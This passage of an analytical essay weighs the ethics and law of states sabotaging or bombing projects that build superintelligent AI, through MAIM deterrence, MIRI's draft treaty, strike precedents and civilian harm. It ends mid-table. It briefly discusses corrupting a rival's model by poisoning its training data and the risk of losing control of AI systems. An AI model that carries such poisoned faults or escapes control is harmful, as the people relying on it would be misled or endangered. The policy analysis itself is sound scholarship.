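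But a lag measured while the leader is still developing new models is only a rough guide to what would happen if it stopped. Companies that are behind can copy the leader's methods and train on its models' answers, so they might slow down without a leader to follow. They might also speed up, because they could hire the leader's researchers and take over its customers. If a government stopped only one American company, its American competitors would benefit first, and they may be much closer behind than the Chinese ones.

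A six-month delay also reduces the risk only if people use it well. Researchers might find a way to control more capable systems, or governments might negotiate limits that bind everyone. If neither happens, the same catastrophe happens six months later. Six more months of life for 8 billion people is worth something, but an intervener shouldn't count it as preventing their deaths.

### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

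The closest precedents for attacking an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the raid in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The raid may therefore have increased the long-term danger.

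Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have disabled about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), considered the evidence of its impact inconclusive and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity increased anyway. Stuxnet did not start a war, so *e* turned out to be low, but the gain was probably low too.

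In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In a leaked preliminary assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after the strikes, so its inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also left outsiders without much of the information they needed to judge the remaining danger.

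Some interventions may have worked. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a secret nuclear reactor, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and was in a civil war from 2011, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to the bombing.

The largest AI data centres are easier for an attacker to find than a hidden nuclear centrifuge hall. But destroying a data centre does not destroy a trained model if a copy of the file exists elsewhere. Bombing also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact, and the host state can give the surviving chips to its leading project.

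Osirak suggests a correction to the simple condition, which assumed that a failed attempt leaves the risk unchanged. An attack could instead persuade the host state to continue in secret with fewer precautions. Call the risk after a failed attempt *f*. The expected gain is then:

*s*(*r* − *r′*) − (1 − *s*)(*f* − *r*)

Suppose *f* is 12%. In the example where rivals continue, the 1-point gain disappears even without counting the risk of escalation. In the example where rivals are also bound, the gain falls from 4 points to 3, which is still more than the 1.5-point risk of escalation.

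### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Stopping one developer would achieve more if its rivals also expected sabotage whenever they tried to race ahead. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in a 2025 paper called "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate and defend the argument, which has five steps:

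1. A state that alone possessed ASI could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well.
2. Other states could not trust a promise to use ASI peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to sabotage it. Frontier data centres are large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.
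4. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and would escalate in stages if it continued.
5. Knowing this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance. The states could then negotiate inspections and other ways to verify that nobody was cheating.

The argument contains both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. He works through the prediction for a case in which the United States leads and China sabotages. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed ASI. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If that also happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking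 a world war. The chance that all three happen is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgements, and a six-month delay is no longer than Scher and colleagues expect from an American pause. To reduce the risk much further, China would have to stop too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If it sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, he thinks the United States would probably escalate. A state that limits its own AI therefore improves the comparison by lowering both *r′* and *e*.

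### Detection, red lines and escalation

MAIM only works if states can tell how close their rivals are to ASI. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A state may attack a harmless project if it overestimates a rival's progress, or act too late if it underestimates that progress. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that once AI systems can do AI research without human help, they might reach ASI within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

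Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this stage would last months to years. If it proved faster, they say, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. That answer is reasonable once inspections exist, but MAIM is supposed to create the pressure that makes states accept inspections, so in the early years states would have to rely on spies. Delaney notes that even good espionage may not be enough, because knowing what a rival has built is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do.

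States also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Delaney points out that a nuclear strike is a discrete event, whereas there is no definite moment at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A developer could increase its computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth attacking over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their own successors. They add that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

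That comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and the attacker would know that it had crossed some line. But a laboratory can hand over its research to AI systems gradually and in private, and its own staff might disagree about when the process had become fully autonomous. This ambiguity would make a vague threat harder to obey.

Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be much of a deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which gives up its AI programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on defending the project, which would slow it down, and that it might switch to less risky methods of development. They do not believe that a state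 expecting sabotage would pursue dominance at all costs. The objection is strongest when only one side has to stop. If stopping also gets the rival to stop, a state gains something that it would not get by waiting to be sabotaged.

The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the target may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to ASI, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even without a doctrine, but this does not show that the doctrine makes war less likely. States that prepare for sabotage acquire the means to carry it out, and their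 rivals may prepare to retaliate.

The two sides also give conflicting advice about how to build data centres. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor them and cyberattacks still work. People who prefer an American lead should want them hardened against attack. A security weakness that lets a foreign government in may also let criminals steal the model.

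Other researchers prefer strategies that do not depend on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The rideout strategy would reduce the risk of war, but it would not by itself stop a developer from losing control of its own system. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment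 could create conditions for cooperation.

### When an attack becomes tempting

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when states would attack to stop a rival from developing AGI. Their working paper later appeared at RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables:

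- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, states have time to catch up and less reason to attack. One remedy is to disperse, harden and duplicate data centres so that an attack is harder to carry out and less effective, but MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable.

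Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The framework describes what would tempt a state to attack, not what would justify the attack. The effectiveness and cost of an attack correspond roughly to the two sides of the inequality, but the balance of power does not appear in it. A state that attacks to preserve its monopoly removes its competitors but keeps its own project, so it does little to reduce the danger that its own system will escape control, and *r′* may be almost as high as *r*. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the attacks states are most likely to make are among those least likely to pass the test.

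Believing in the danger does not solve this problem. Clark observes that leaders who take AGI seriously are also the most likely to attack. The same warning could lead one government to license its developers and another to bomb a rival's developers.

### Harms that other people choose to do

Many of the harms of an intervention result from others' reactions to it. Dobos, in *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences*, calls these mediated consequences. For example, a host state might retaliate, or an aggressive government might use the intervention as a precedent for attacking a company that poses no danger. It is not obvious that the intervener should be held responsible for what these others choose to do.

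Most people assume that a state deciding whether to intervene should count the harm that others would do in reaction. Dobos challenges this by comparing interveners with rebels. Imagine people who face mass murder by their own government and could overthrow it with little harm, except that their success would frighten a dictator elsewhere into killing his own citizens. Dobos thinks they may still rebel, even if the dictator would kill more people than the rebellion would save. He asks why, if rebels may disregard such reactions, a foreign state that comes to their rescue may not do the same.

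One possible answer is that people are responsible for reactions they can reasonably foresee. An English court held a decorator liable for a burglary because he had left a client's house unlocked. Another court did not hold a London council liable when its burst water main left a house empty and squatters wrecked it, because squatting was so unexpected in that neighbourhood. Dobos sees no evidence that foreign interventions are much more likely than rebellions to provoke harmful reactions, so he does not think foreseeability explains the difference.

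A better answer is that rebels have special duties to the people they fight for, whereas an intervener usually owes the same duty to everyone it might harm. Dobos finds this persuasive but limited, because a state that armed the dictator may owe his victims more than it owes other foreigners. He also considers the view that rebels, unlike interveners, would themselves suffer terribly if they did nothing. But if a victim may defend himself despite what his attacker will do to others, it seems he may also ask a bodyguard or a passer-by to defend him. Dobos is not entirely convinced by any of the three answers.

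His argument offers only limited support for attacking an AI project. He deliberately confines it to harm suffered by people whom the intervention is not meant to benefit. If the purpose is to save everyone from extinction, the people who would die in a retaliatory war are among those the intervener claims to be saving, so the intervener cannot leave their deaths out of the calculation.

If a rival builds the system instead, the intervention has failed to prevent the catastrophe, even if the intervener is not to blame for the rival's decision. In the inequality, the rival's response therefore lowers the benefit of intervening. This holds even on the view that nobody is responsible for other people's choices.

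Dobos's argument is stronger for indirect effects on third parties. Suppose a government closes a dangerous laboratory on its own territory, and a dictator uses the closure as an excuse to shut down a harmless AI company that his critics use. It would be odd to say that the first government had to leave the laboratory open. A foreign strike is different because the attacker can expect retaliation, has an intelligence service to help it predict what form the retaliation will take, and usually has other options.

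### What delay costs

Stopping AI development also means losing, or at least postponing, its benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. Because the treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems, the main loss would be what more advanced systems could have done, and nobody knows how much that is.

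A rough calculation shows when the deaths caused by delaying AI would outweigh the lives saved by reducing its risks. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. With a world population of 8 billion, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, more than would be lost in 25 years of delay. Reducing it by one hundredth of a point would save 800,000, fewer than would be lost in four months. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%, and it treats expected deaths as decisive, which is open to the objections about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes.

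The comparison should also use the amount by which the intervention would change the benefits and the risk. If a Chinese company would develop the same medicines six months after an American company stopped, the intervention delays those medicines by only six months, but it may delay the catastrophe by only six months too. An intervener who assumes that rivals will quickly replace the benefits must also account for those rivals when calculating the risk.

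Delay may also have political drawbacks. According to Delaney, reasonable people disagree about the value of a future shared between the United States and China compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who fears Chinese power may therefore reject a joint slowdown even though it would reduce the risk of extinction. Better evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

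### Who has to prove what

The terms in the inequality are so uncertain that people can use it to reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that *r* is 10% and experts place *r′* between 2% and 8%, *s* between 0.3 and 0.7, and *e* between 0.5% and 3%. The expected gain could then be anything from 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. Depending on which values in these ranges are used, the strike could greatly reduce the total risk or increase it.

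What to do in such a case depends on who bears the burden of proof. The 2001 commission placed it on the intervener, who has to show that the consequences are probably no worse than those of inaction. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect move part of it to the developer's state. They argue that if a rival protects its AI project against sabotage and refuses demands for transparency, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a responsible developer might build the same protections as an aggressor, to prevent theft or keep a dangerous model from escaping, so they are weak evidence of intent.

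It makes more sense to divide the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence. A regulator can fairly ask the developer to show that *r* is low. The intervener knows its own plans, so it has to show that *s* is high enough, that *r′* is much lower than *r*, and that *e* is small. A developer's failure to prove that its system is safe does not establish any of these three claims.

One objection is that this rule makes inaction too easy to justify. An intervener can never prove how a nuclear-armed state will react, so the rule protects the most dangerous projects if they are in the most powerful countries. This is unfair, and the commission accepted the unfairness when it concluded that military action against major powers would probably always fail the test. But treating all states alike would not help the people killed in a resulting nuclear war. The unfairness is a reason to look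 for measures with a low *e*, such as trade restrictions or an agreement between the powers, before considering an attack.

Another objection is that waiting may be the worse choice. If the chance to stop a catastrophe is about to disappear, an intervener that asks for more evidence has in effect chosen to let the project continue. This objection is sound when the danger is imminent and irreversible. When it is not, an order to pause for inspection also gives diplomats time to approach the rivals, while a strike may destroy both the evidence and the other side's willingness to talk.

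Interveners can also improve the evidence before they act. A government can put its own AI projects under inspection, obtain matching commitments from other states and find out whether those states would honour them. This gives outsiders some reason to believe *r′* would be low. A government that demands a halt abroad while continuing the same work at home gives them good reason to think *r′* would stay high.

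## Last resort, proper purpose and proportionate means

A government can be wrong to attack a developer even if stopping it would reduce the danger. A warning might have been enough, the government's real aim might be to weaken a rival, or the attack might destroy much more than necessary. The most detailed rules against such wrongs in the AI case are in Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The article authorises Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, against projects to build ASI, and tries to limit those actions.

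### The airstrike proposal of 2023

The idea predates the draft treaty. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the shutdown agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

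VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. He had proposed conventional strikes, but critics who understood this still objected. They argued that if China threatened to bomb American AI laboratories unless they closed, the United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably hide its data centres and speed up its research. Countries alarmed enough to risk war could instead impose sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. Critics also thought it plainly wrong to bomb a small country that had signed no agreement and wanted to use AI to find medicines. And false intelligence about a secret data centre could start a needless war.

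Others disputed the precedents. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a critic pointed out that Israel's raid on Osirak was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it, but still thought Israel was right to act. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) wants force to work as it does in a well-run legal system, where people know the rules and can avoid punishment by following them. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have other countries first tell it to shut the data centre down, and destroy the building with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He thinks vague threats are more dangerous than plain ones, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for weakness. *Wouldn't some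 nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also recommends giving clear warning. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

Article XII meets several of the objections. It puts sanctions before force, forbids pretexts and requires the attacker to explain itself in public. The draft also has the United States and China lead the coalition together, so that neither has to give the other an ultimatum. But it allows attacks on countries that never joined, and it has no special provision for a nuclear-armed country that refuses to stop. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for North Korea, and he would go ahead with the attack despite the risk. His view relies on a guess about how one government would behave under attack, and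 clear rules do not make that guess much safer to rely on.

### Credible evidence, and countries that never joined

Paragraph 2 allows a signatory to act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working to develop or deploy ASI in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The requirement is meant to prevent attacks based on rumour, but the article does not define credible evidence, and the attacking state makes the first judgement itself. Credible evidence can also turn out to be wrong. In 2002 many governments believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the invaders found no stockpiles. The requirement is also well below Dipert's standard of "all but certain".

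The word "imminently" in Article XII restricts the use of force less than it seems to. Only the prohibited work has to be imminent, whereas the *Caroline* standard requires an imminent attack by the other side. A government could therefore bomb a data centre the week before a training run began, even if the run was one of many steps towards an ASI that was still years away.

The violations that count include hiding chips and doing restricted research. Under the treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford to break this rule. Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate", and whether a missile would be a permissible response depends on that requirement.

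Necessity limits the attacker more than proportionality does. If the harm to be prevented is human extinction, almost any amount of damage looks proportionate, but necessity still rules out a missile whenever a police raid or cutting a power cable would be enough. The list of measures in paragraph 3 adds little protection because it only gives examples. It mentions chips and facilities but does not rule out killing researchers, which Israel did when it attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

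Paragraph 2 applies to members and non-members alike, including any country that has withdrawn from the treaty, even if it gave 12 months' notice and handed over or disabled its chips. This closes a loophole, because an ASI built outside the treaty would be just as dangerous. But a treaty cannot legally bind a country that has not agreed to it, and the UN Charter's ban on force overrides other treaties. Paragraph 1 therefore relies on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

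The moral argument for including non-members is stronger than the legal one. Refusing to sign a treaty doesn't give anyone the right to endanger everyone else. But the attacker has to prove the danger, not just a breach of the treaty's limits, since a non-member never accepted those limits. Non-members also have less protection against abuse, since only members can use the treaty's procedure for complaints about the misuse of Protective Actions.

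### How long to try milder measures

According to paragraph 2, Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort". Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", states should first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The paragraph does not require states to try all of these or set a minimum time for trying them, so a government could impose a few visa bans one day and launch missiles the next without clearly breaking the rule.

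The emergency exception leaves even more room for abuse. Paragraph 1 justifies pre-emptive action by the "scale and speed" of threats from ASI. By that reasoning, nearly every ASI project is time-sensitive, and a government that wanted to attack would rarely have to try anything else first.

In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues describe last resort more strictly, saying that military action should come only "after all other diplomacy has failed". Taken literally, this would rule out force forever, because diplomats can always try again. Waiting for diplomacy to fail could also use up the time in which force would work. Sanctions often take years to have an effect, while a training run may finish in months, and once the developer has copied the model elsewhere, destroying the data centre achieves little. Israel gave a similar reason for the timing of the Osirak raid, saying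 that it had to bomb the reactor before the reactor started operating because a later attack could have spread radioactive material.

On a more reasonable reading of last resort, which the 2001 commission shared, an intervener may use force if it has good grounds for believing that nothing milder would work in time. A government may then skip a measure that is hopeless, but not one that is merely slow or inconvenient.

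A simple calculation shows how much difference the delay makes. Let *s* be the chance that a strike would succeed now, *s′* the chance that it would succeed after a delay, and *m* the chance that a milder measure works during the delay. A government that tries the milder measure first, and strikes only if that fails, stops the project with probability:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s′*

Suppose *s* is 50% and waiting a month reduces it to 30%. If the milder measure has a 30% chance of working, trying it first gives a 51% chance of stopping the project. That is slightly better than striking at once, and in 30% of cases no strike is needed. If waiting would make a strike impossible, the milder measure needs a 50% chance of working to match an immediate strike. Even then, a government might accept a somewhat lower chance of success in order to avoid a war.

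Some milder measures take very little time. Under the draft treaty, a member accused of a violation has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues chose these deadlines hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. So between members, an emergency should justify skipping every other step only if even a week is too long to wait. Article XII would be much harder to abuse if it included that limit.

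The reasonable reading has its own weakness, because a government that wants to attack will tend to predict that sanctions would fail. It should at least have to say which measures it considered and why it expects each to fail or take too long. Other governments could then offer to try one of those measures.

### Sabotage below the legal bar on force

Cyber operations are the first of the measures in paragraph 3, and some of them may be legal even without a treaty. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider ways the United States could slow China's AI development. They concentrate on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong things.

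International law forbids states to use force against each other unless the target state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the attacker is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force, so a state would not need any of these exceptions. The state would still have to respect the rule of non-intervention, and they think whether it did would depend on its intent. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions, that might be coercion, but a carefully designed operation might not be. They do not recommend such operations, and they concede that there is little state practice to go on and that each case would need its own analysis.

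The second step is weaker. Under the control model, corrupting a training run to keep China from developing an AI system is coercion even without a demand. The more reliably the sabotage stops the project, the more clearly it breaks the rule. An operation that only wastes a few weeks of the developer's time is easier to defend legally but does little to prevent a catastrophe. Sovereignty may be a further obstacle. France holds that a cyberattack can violate its sovereignty even without coercion, whereas Britain denies that international law contains such a rule.

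Poisoned data can also make the danger worse. If the developer does not notice it, the developer may release a model with hidden faults to hospitals or banks. If the fear is that people will lose control of an AI system, secretly making the system less predictable works against the purpose of intervening. Interrupting the power supply or disabling the chips would be safer, although an operation that did physical damage would be more likely to count as a use of force, as many lawyers argue Stuxnet was.

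Data poisoning works best in secret, but a developer that does not know why its training run failed cannot give in to a demand and will probably start again. Secret sabotage therefore does little to support a deterrence regime such as MAIM, and it conflicts with Article XII's requirement of a public explanation.

Corn and Jensen's analysis also casts doubt on the legal basis of Article XII. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. Scher and colleagues could reply that an ASI capable of killing everyone is very different from the AI research Corn and Jensen had in mind. But a company that expects its system to be safe is still not obviously preparing an armed attack.

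### What civilians lose when a data centre is hit

Under paragraph 4, states minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The clause is meant to keep attackers from destroying hospitals' computer systems along with a developer's. But an attacker can avoid it by claiming that a safer method was impractical or that the mission required the damage.

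The law of armed conflict is stricter. It requires all feasible precautions and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission required that harm. The treaty could not lower this standard for strikes on non-members, because the law protects civilians in every war between states, whatever the reasons for the war.

Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 gave some idea of what civilians could lose, though the strikes were acts of war and had nothing to do with stopping an AI developer. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, perhaps by accident. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026) describes fires and power cuts at the Emirati sites, and further damage as firefighters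 put out the flames. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps. On 11 March, ten days after the first strikes, the two Emirati centres were still not working normally.

These reported effects are fairly mild, but *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) explains why another strike could do much more harm. Hospitals, water suppliers, electricity grids, transport systems and aid agencies may all rely on the same data centres. The paper does not report that any of these services failed in the Emirates. But damage to a single data centre can affect a very large number of people. A fire at one in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

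Moffet and Travers argue that a physical strike cannot single out particular servers unless they are kept apart from the rest. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters once part of a building has a military use. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a lawful target and do not count damage to its civilian parts as civilian harm, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. On the Red Cross's view, an attacker who could feasibly use a cyber operation against specific servers would have to do so instead of using a missile.

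AI developers often rent computing power from the same companies that serve banks and governments, so an attack on a rented cluster could cut off many people who have nothing to do with the developer. A site built only for training AI has fewer unrelated users, though the developer may also use it to run models that hospitals or schools depend on. The attacker should find out who uses a site before deciding how to disable it. It could also warn other customers to move their data, but that would give the developer time to copy its model.

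A more basic problem is that an AI developer's data centre may not be a lawful target. According to Just Security, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre used to train a commercial model might meet neither condition, however dangerous the model. The prevailing view is that attackers who are in doubt must presume a building is civilian. The draft treaty, by contrast, presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build ASI. A strike that Article XII allows could therefore be a war crime.

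### Pretexts

Paragraph 5 forbids states from using Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. It also prohibits permanent occupation and annexation. Without such a rule, a government could use fear of ASI as an excuse to start a war it already wanted.

The paragraph limits Protective Actions to preventing ASI, but its list of pretexts omits the most tempting one, getting ahead in AI. Corn and Jensen discuss data poisoning as a way for the United States to offset a Chinese advantage. The same operation could be used to prevent extinction, and an outsider looking at the damaged data could not tell which purpose it served. The paragraph also does not rule out a temporary occupation, which can last for years.

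Motives are also usually mixed. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for Protective Actions. Less than two months earlier, the United States had passed a law making it American policy to support removing Saddam Hussein's government, and the bombing may have served both aims. The 2001 commission asked only that protecting people be the primary purpose, because hardly any state could intervene if every attack with a mixed motive were illegitimate.

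A government's actions are better evidence of its primary purpose than its statements. A government that intervenes mainly because it fears ASI should apply the same limits to its own developers and its allies' developers. It should accept an offer to shut the project down under inspection, even if that leaves a hostile government in power. And it should destroy captured chips or put them under international control, because shipping them to its own laboratories would give it the developer's advantage.

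### The public statement and the ban on reprisals

Paragraph 6 requires the attacker to issue a public statement with each Protective Action. In it, the attacker must explain the action's protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and commit to stopping when stated conditions are met. This should keep the attacker's aims from growing during the operation and help the target see that it is not facing an invasion.

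But the attacker may delay the statement until "security permits", so it might never disclose secret sabotage. It also does not have to publish its evidence or explain why milder measures would have failed. Some intelligence has to stay secret to protect its sources, but a government could show it to a few countries that have no stake in the dispute. This would make it possible to apply Dipert's test of whether numerous like-minded states find the evidence persuasive.

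Paragraph 8 is meant to prevent a spiral of retaliation. Members agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or aggression, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. This protects the attacker from other members but not from a non-member, which has made no such promise and may be the most likely target. A member that is bombed can still claim that the attack was not measured, and it would probably face great pressure at home to hit back.

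The ban could also protect a state that attacked without justification. Sanctions are one of the few peaceful ways to punish such a state, but members that suspect a pretext may hesitate to impose them until the Executive Council has reviewed the attack. A better rule would forbid armed retaliation by other members but let them impose temporary sanctions if the attacker refused to show its evidence.

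### When the intervener has to stop

A Protective Action has to end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or loses its chips or other assets for building ASI, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. This requirement is meant to keep a limited operation from becoming permanent.

The wording is less clear about when the intervener must stop. Paragraph 5 requires verification that "the threat no longer exists", which is much harder to establish than the end of a training run. The developer's staff still know how to build the system, and no inspection can prove that nobody has hidden a copy of the model. If the intervener insists on such proof, it could continue the coercion indefinitely.

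Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the related question of when states should relax a treaty limit on training. Finke reviewed earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, including by accuracy (how well they track the real risk) and verifiability. The last column of the table applies some of them, by analogy, to ending an intervention.

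| Condition in Finke's paper | Accuracy | Verifiability | Counterpart for an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Sanctions lapse on a set date unless states renew them |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Inspectors find no new violation for a set period |
| Global AI development project | Medium | High | The developer's work moves under international supervision |
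| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Independent experts confirm that the developer can control its systems |

The most accurate condition in the table, that someone can build ASI safely, is not the easiest to verify and could take decades to meet. It is also the wrong condition for ending most interventions. It is relevant to when limits on AI development should be lifted, but the intervener should stop using force once the developer has stopped breaking those limits. Otherwise a country could remain under attack or blockade until scientists had solved a problem that it did not cause.

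A period without violations is easier to check, but someone who wants the intervention to continue could stage an incident, as Finke warns for treaties. Inspectors should therefore investigate each reported violation before counting it. A time limit would also help. It doesn't measure the danger, but it forces governments to decide again whether the coercion is still justified. For a whole treaty, Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members cannot agree on them, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. Five years would be far too long for a blockade, which can cause serious hardship within weeks.

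The target also needs to believe that compliance will bring relief. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for lifting its ban on Iraqi oil exports. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. That left Saddam Hussein with less reason to meet them. A developer's government would likewise have less reason to comply if it expected the sanctions or attacks to continue whatever it did.

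Inspectors can also lose access because of an attack, as in Iran in 2025, which makes it harder to show that the danger has ended. An intervener should therefore arrange for inspections before it acts, and offer to stop as soon as inspectors have access and confirm that the prohibited work has ended. Ordinary monitoring can then guard against the developer trying again.

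## The consent of the people affected

Nobody has asked the people of the world whether a company may risk their lives to build a more powerful AI system, and they would not be asked before a government bombed the company's data centre to save them. They could object in both cases that they never agreed, but the objection means something different in each. It also has a different meaning when the host state raises it.

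### Three kinds of consent

- Consent to the developer's risk is agreement by the affected public that the developer may expose them to danger.
- Consent to defence is agreement by the people in danger that an intervener may protect them by a particular means.
- Host-state consent is permission from the government on whose territory the intervener acts.

A person who objects to what a developer is doing may not consent to an intervention against it. A pacifist in Kenya, for example, may object to anyone building ASI and object just as strongly to anyone bombing the builders. Her complaint against the developer does not permit a foreign air force to kill on her behalf.

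| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
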